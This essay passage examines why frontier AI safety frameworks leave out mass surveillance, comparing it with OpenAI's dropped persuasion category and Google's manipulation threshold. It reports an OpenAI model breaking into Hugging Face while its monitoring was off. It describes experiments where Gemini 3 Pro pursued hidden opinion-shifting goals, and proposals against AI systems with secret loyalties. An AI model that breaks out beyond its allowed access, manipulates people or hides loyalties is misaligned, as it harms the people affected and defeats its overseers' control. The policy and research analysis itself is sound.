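The dispute supports the hypothesis in that limiting government surveillance turned out to be expensive. CNA reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Any rival with defence contracts could conclude that setting similar limits would risk similar losses, though Anthropic survived comfortably. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC presenter who put the company's value at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

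The risk to other developers depends on which court understood the episode better. If the government was mainly punishing public criticism, as the California court found, then a framework that named state surveillance as a severe risk might be punished too, because frameworks are public. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the risk comes from restrictions that a supplier builds into its model. Publishing a test result would then be fairly safe, but a threshold that triggered technical limits on bulk profiling might give the Pentagon grounds for another designation.

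It's also unclear how much of the punishment had to do with surveillance. Michael defended the designation again on 20 November. In the remarks Freedom Bunker quotes, he complained that Anthropic wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development, but didn't mention surveillance. The Pentagon might have settled if Anthropic had given way on weapons and refused only the commercial data, but there is no way to know.

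The timing counts against the hypothesis. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and surveillance was missing from developers' tracked risks well before the Pentagon punished anyone. A company can anticipate trouble, but fear of a designation that nobody had yet threatened is a weak explanation for the original omission. At most, the dispute gives developers a new reason not to add surveillance to their frameworks.

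Anthropic's behaviour is even harder to reconcile with this argument. In January and February 2026 the company named surveillance as a grave danger in an essay, in emails to the Pentagon and in a public statement, and accepted the consequences. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy that February and still didn't list surveillance there. A company afraid to raise the subject is unlikely to have fought over it in public and then left it out of a technical document that far fewer people read. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic saw surveillance as a question of what customers may do, which belongs in a contract, though it could instead have been avoiding a second quarrel while it negotiated the first.

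That choice left Anthropic with a policy it couldn't enforce technically. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model. The company had risked its government business over a promise it couldn't check. A capability assessment wouldn't have fixed that, but it would have given Amodei measurements to show Michael. Without them, he had to rely on general claims about what AI makes possible.

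OpenAI's principles for national security work also mention surveillance. Developers are clearly willing to name the subject, so the hypothesis needs to be narrower. They may be reluctant to promise tests and safeguards that would apply whichever government is asking, because a published threshold can't be negotiated in private the way a contract exception can.

### Explanations that don't need politics

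The frameworks' origins explain much of the gap without reference to customers. METR, which first proposed them, studies what AI systems can do autonomously, and the early documents grew out of worries about weapons and loss of control. People with those worries would naturally list pathogens, cyberattacks and runaway models. Surveillance could have been left out simply because nobody in the original group specialised in it and later frameworks copied the list.

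This account fits the evidence at least as well as political sensitivity does, and it explains Anthropic's case better, because a company can care a great deal about surveillance and still not think its framework is the place to address it. It doesn't explain as well why the omission has remained through so many revisions, especially after surveillance became the subject of a famous dispute. Politics may matter more in explaining that, since any company that added the risk now would seem to be taking a side.

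Draft frameworks and testimony from the people who wrote them could show how much politics mattered. Another useful test would be to see which risks a group chose when it sold nothing to governments. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice are close to such a group. They had no Pentagon contract to protect, and they also left surveillance off the list of compulsory risks. But they were writing for the European Commission and gave weight to the risks developers already assessed, so some of the same influences may have reached them indirectly.

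## Manipulation as a test case, and proposals to track surveillance

Scale, dual use, measurement and politics are reasons to leave manipulation out of a frontier safety framework as well as surveillance. Manipulation usually does a little harm to each of many people, draws on skills that teachers and doctors need, is hard to measure, and can affect who wins an election. If these were good enough reasons to leave surveillance out, they should have kept manipulation out too, but developers have disagreed about whether to include it. OpenAI tracked persuasion for sixteen months and dropped it in April 2025, Google added a manipulation threshold that September, and the EU code requires every signatory to assess the risk.

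### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of its four risk categories. A model would reach the High level if it could persuade people about as well as a political candidate or the leader of a national movement. It would reach the Critical level if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest.

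OpenAI had a rough test for persuasion. It compared arguments written by its o1 model with arguments people had posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model did better than about 80% of the human writers. OpenAI rated it Medium for persuasion, a level at which the company's rules allowed release.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category, saying that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It moved the subject to other documents and teams. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policy restricts political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws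 that help people trace where a piece of content came from. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing models for this risk before release.

The point about severe harm is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 even though it already defined catastrophic risk partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. So the company's view of persuasion changed more than its definition did, and it didn't explain why.

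Critics objected to the removal at once. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, noting that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models come close to posing it.

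The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wanted persuasion to be at least a Research Category. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but doubted that it could deal with a model at the old Critical level. The only technical ground he could find for removing persuasion was OpenAI's rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought persuasion could well be irremediable, because people persuaded by a model may not want the effect undone. Surveillance is similarly hard to remedy where the people who run it also control the courts.

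An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, and that terms of service are a reasonable place to deal with it. OpenAI had also promised to keep studying the persuasive abilities of its models. All of this could be said of surveillance almost word for word, so persuasion is the best available guide to how OpenAI might defend that omission, although the company gave its reason about a similar risk and not about surveillance itself.

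### Google's threshold and how Google tests for it

A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold is exploratory, and Google expects that it may change substantially.

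Google recommends only moderate security for a model at this level, because the harm would develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's criteria treat slow, remediable harm as a reason to leave a risk out, whereas Google includes the risk and recommends lighter safeguards. A developer that thought surveillance too slow to count as an emergency could likewise include it with lighter safeguards.

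Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes process harm, which a person suffers when someone bypasses their reasoning, from outcome harm, the harm that follows. The framework covers only outcome harm, including economic, physical and psychological damage and the weakening of democracy. Google's own experts chose which high-risk areas to examine.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the tests in detail. The researchers ran nine experiments on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side, while the others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinions in a particular direction. The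 researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of those chats and gave it only the goal in the other half.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the finance experiments, they could stake a small bonus on the investment they had chosen.

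On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, and telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. On finance, it also made people more willing to stake their bonus, with or without that instruction. But on health, the model given only a goal, with no instruction to manipulate, was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already held. In the policy chats, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses when told to and 8.8% when not, but using them more often didn't consistently make it more successful.

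Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a ranking of models by how much they manipulate on one task doesn't carry over to another. A developer therefore can't run one manipulation test and assume that the result holds for other countries or tasks.

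These experiments also don't measure severe harm. Researchers can't ethically ruin a participant's finances to test a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes as an indicator. They reason that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. A surveillance test would need the same step, from a readable profile to mass repression, and Google took it on fairly thin evidence. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it didn't reach the alert level.

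Surveillance skills are in one respect easier to test than manipulation. Testers can check whether a model re-identified the right person, whereas a changed opinion may result from manipulation or from a good argument. Google's measure of success counts both kinds of opinion change.

### What let manipulation in

Manipulation has an obvious link to elections, so politicians have good reason to care about it. In 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code lists harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. It is unclear whether the complaint made a difference, but no comparable group of legislators seems to have fought for the code to cover surveillance risks.

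The threat scenarios are also easy to picture. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes terrorist groups that radicalise vulnerable people and political campaigns that tailor messages to hundreds of thousands of social media users. Surveillance scenarios are at least as clear, and Xinjiang is a real example. The two risks are probably treated differently because of who gets hurt. An elected politician can lose office because a foreign power manipulated voters, but may also be in charge of the agency that carries out surveillance. This is an inference about motives that nobody who drafted a framework has confirmed.

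*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google's new manipulation threshold builds on the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. It doesn't mention the law. Researchers have also published experiments relevant to surveillance, on re-identification and trait inference, but no developer has used them to build a threat model that ends in a severe outcome.

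Legal pressure is the other possible explanation. Google announced its manipulation threshold about two months after the final EU code appeared. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, then brought manipulation back a year later, in the document it wrote for regulators in May 2026. METR's template framework (2025) has the same four primary risks as the code, so a company that adopts it would cover manipulation from the start.

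But the law can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic and xAI also signed the code's safety chapter, yet neither has a manipulation threshold in the frameworks discussed earlier, and OpenAI's main framework still doesn't have one. It seems most likely that the code led companies to cover manipulation in their compliance documents, while Google's research made it willing to include manipulation in its main framework. There is some research on surveillance too, but no legal pressure to cover it, since the code mentions privacy only as an example of a risk to consider.

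Dual use didn't prevent any of this, even though a model that can talk someone out of a good investment can presumably also talk a smoker into quitting. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes a way around the problem. A developer specifies an outcome it won't tolerate, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring it about, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of them. For surveillance, the outcome might be a government finding and detaining thousands of critics it couldn't otherwise have identified. "Uniquely" would be a demanding test, though, because an agency with crude software and fifty analysts could already find many critics.

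### Proposals on surveillance and concentrated power

Mass surveillance is more than a large number of privacy violations because it can help people take or keep power. Several people have proposed controls on using AI for that purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, which is the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate. Some of them may refuse to help overthrow a government, but AI systems might do the same work without refusing.

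"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risks: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models. It recommends that developers adopt rules against helping with coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, protect models from theft, and share information about what their models can do. It also recommends that several independent institutions have access to advanced models, and that governments limit how much military AI any one person can command.

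These measures would restrain a leader who tried to take over suddenly. They would do less to stop an elected government that expands its surveillance a little each year under laws it has passed, since no single step would look like a coup. They also depend partly on company leaders agreeing to restrict themselves. Wider access to a powerful model makes it harder for one group to dominate, but also lets more people misuse it.

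Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, deals with surveillance more directly. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* quotes his warning that a government might "simply generate a complete list of anyone who disagrees" with it, including people who had never expressed their disagreement. This scenario closely resembles that of the agency with records on 10 million people. Amodei proposes firm limits on domestic mass surveillance, new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment, but not a capability threshold.

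A constitutional amendment in the United States takes many years if it succeeds at all, and models are improving much faster than that. This is a better objection to Amodei's proposal than the usual one, that nobody elected him, which the Pentagon pressed hard in its dispute with his company. That objection has less force here because he is asking legislators to act.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report had a section on risks to privacy. The 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations, concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has a section on influence and manipulation but none on privacy. Experts who study what is new about the best models seem to choose much the same risks as the developers.

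Wen and Li come closest to asking for a surveillance test, since they want developers to check for re-identification before releasing a model. Like Davidson and colleagues and Amodei, they don't say what score should trigger safeguards, so a developer that wanted a surveillance threshold would have to write it largely from scratch.

### The case for narrow frameworks

Each tracked risk creates a good deal of work. Under OpenAI's rules, staff must maintain a threat model, test every covered release, and report the results in writing to an internal safety group. If a model crosses a threshold, they must write another report on whether the safeguards are good enough. Tracking ten risks would take roughly three times as much work as tracking the current three, often in the last weeks before a release.

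Recent events strengthen this argument. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the monitoring that might have caught it wasn't running. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI already tracked cyberattack as a risk, so one could reasonably conclude that it should get better at handling the risks on its list before adding more. Privacy work and monitoring the training cluster would need different specialists, but the two would still compete for money, computing power and the attention of the people who decide on a release.

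A broad framework could also make promises to halt less credible. METR lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of these documents. Such a promise is most valuable when the threshold is rarely crossed and everyone takes it seriously. If a developer set a surveillance threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of a readable profile since 2021, today's models would have passed it long ago at the prices guessed earlier ($50 for an analyst and 10 cents for a model). The developer would then have to withdraw products that its rivals also sell, or find a reason to keep selling them.

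OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI admits this publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. That exception might apply from the first day if the framework tracked surveillance. If a company got used to crossing a threshold and carrying on, outsiders would have less reason to believe that it would stop when the risk was a pathogen. I find this the most convincing argument for a short list of tracked risks.

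Tracking surveillance would also duplicate the work of privacy regulators, who, at least in Europe, already deal with agencies and data brokers and can demand records and impose fines. A developer would be adding its own judgment about what counts as lawful monitoring in dozens of countries. Exemptions for national security weaken this argument for the agencies that matter most, but it is sound for employers, insurers and ordinary police work.

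Concentrating on physical harm also has a precedent. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on a safety standard meant for settings where protecting life and physical integrity comes first. They also point out that the scope of a risk process determines which harms the company emphasizes and whom it consults. A developer that starts from product safety will tend to consult biologists and security engineers, and may never hear from anyone who studies political repression.

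### Five ways to cover surveillance

The objections about attention and halting apply mainly to a full threshold. Developers and legislatures have less demanding options, and could combine several.

| Option | What it would involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full threshold | Testing before each major release, with safeguards or a halt above a set level | Nobody can yet justify a particular level |
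| Research category | Work on threat models and tests, with published summaries | Triggers no safeguards and can last indefinitely |
| Reporting in system cards | Publishing surveillance test results with each new model | The developer can change the test or stop reporting |
| Contract disclosure | Publishing which government customers have exceptions to surveillance rules, and on what terms | Secrecy around classified work |
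| Legislation | Limits on what agencies may do with AI and personal data | Slow, and governments often exempt themselves |

A research category for surveillance best fits the present state of knowledge. At OpenAI, the internal safety group would periodically review the findings. Google's lower tier of tracked levels is somewhat stronger, because reaching one prompts a proportionate response. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises that tier for dealing with risks before they become severe. However, OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a bad sign, because in 2025 the company could have moved it to the research list, as it did with nuclear weapons, but chose to remove it altogether.

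OpenAI has said that outside organisations will help revise its framework, according to Constantin, so someone may soon be able to ask for a surveillance category. It is unclear whether OpenAI would seriously consider the request, since it dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

Developers could report results sooner in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A developer could run a re-identification test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse and publish the score next to those of earlier models, without having to decide what score is too high. Outsiders would then see whether the ability was growing. But developers don't always publish system cards. Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

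OpenAI could also rely on the Model Spec to address surveillance, as it did for persuasion. Zvi observed in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the November 2026 revision gives more emphasis to not exposing private personal information in the section on its highest-ranking rules. That may help someone whose ex-husband wants her address. But the rule might never apply to an agency that uploads its own records and asks for neutral summaries, because the agency isn't asking the model to expose anything.

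Contract disclosure would address a different gap and requires no test. The public can't see the exceptions developers grant, but a company could publish the number of government customers with tailored surveillance terms, and the terms themselves where the work isn't classified. Americans would have learned more about commercial bulk data from this than from any capability score. Disclosure would also be the option most likely to annoy these customers, so a company that fears losing them has a reason to wait for a law that makes every rival disclose too.

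Only legislation can bind government agencies, including those that run downloaded models on their own computers. It can also settle who sets the limits, which the Pentagon and some of its critics agree shouldn't be a company. Transformer argues that companies must defend civil liberties until legislators act. Companies could do this in part by measuring what their models add to surveillance, which would also give legislators firmer evidence than a chief executive's warning.
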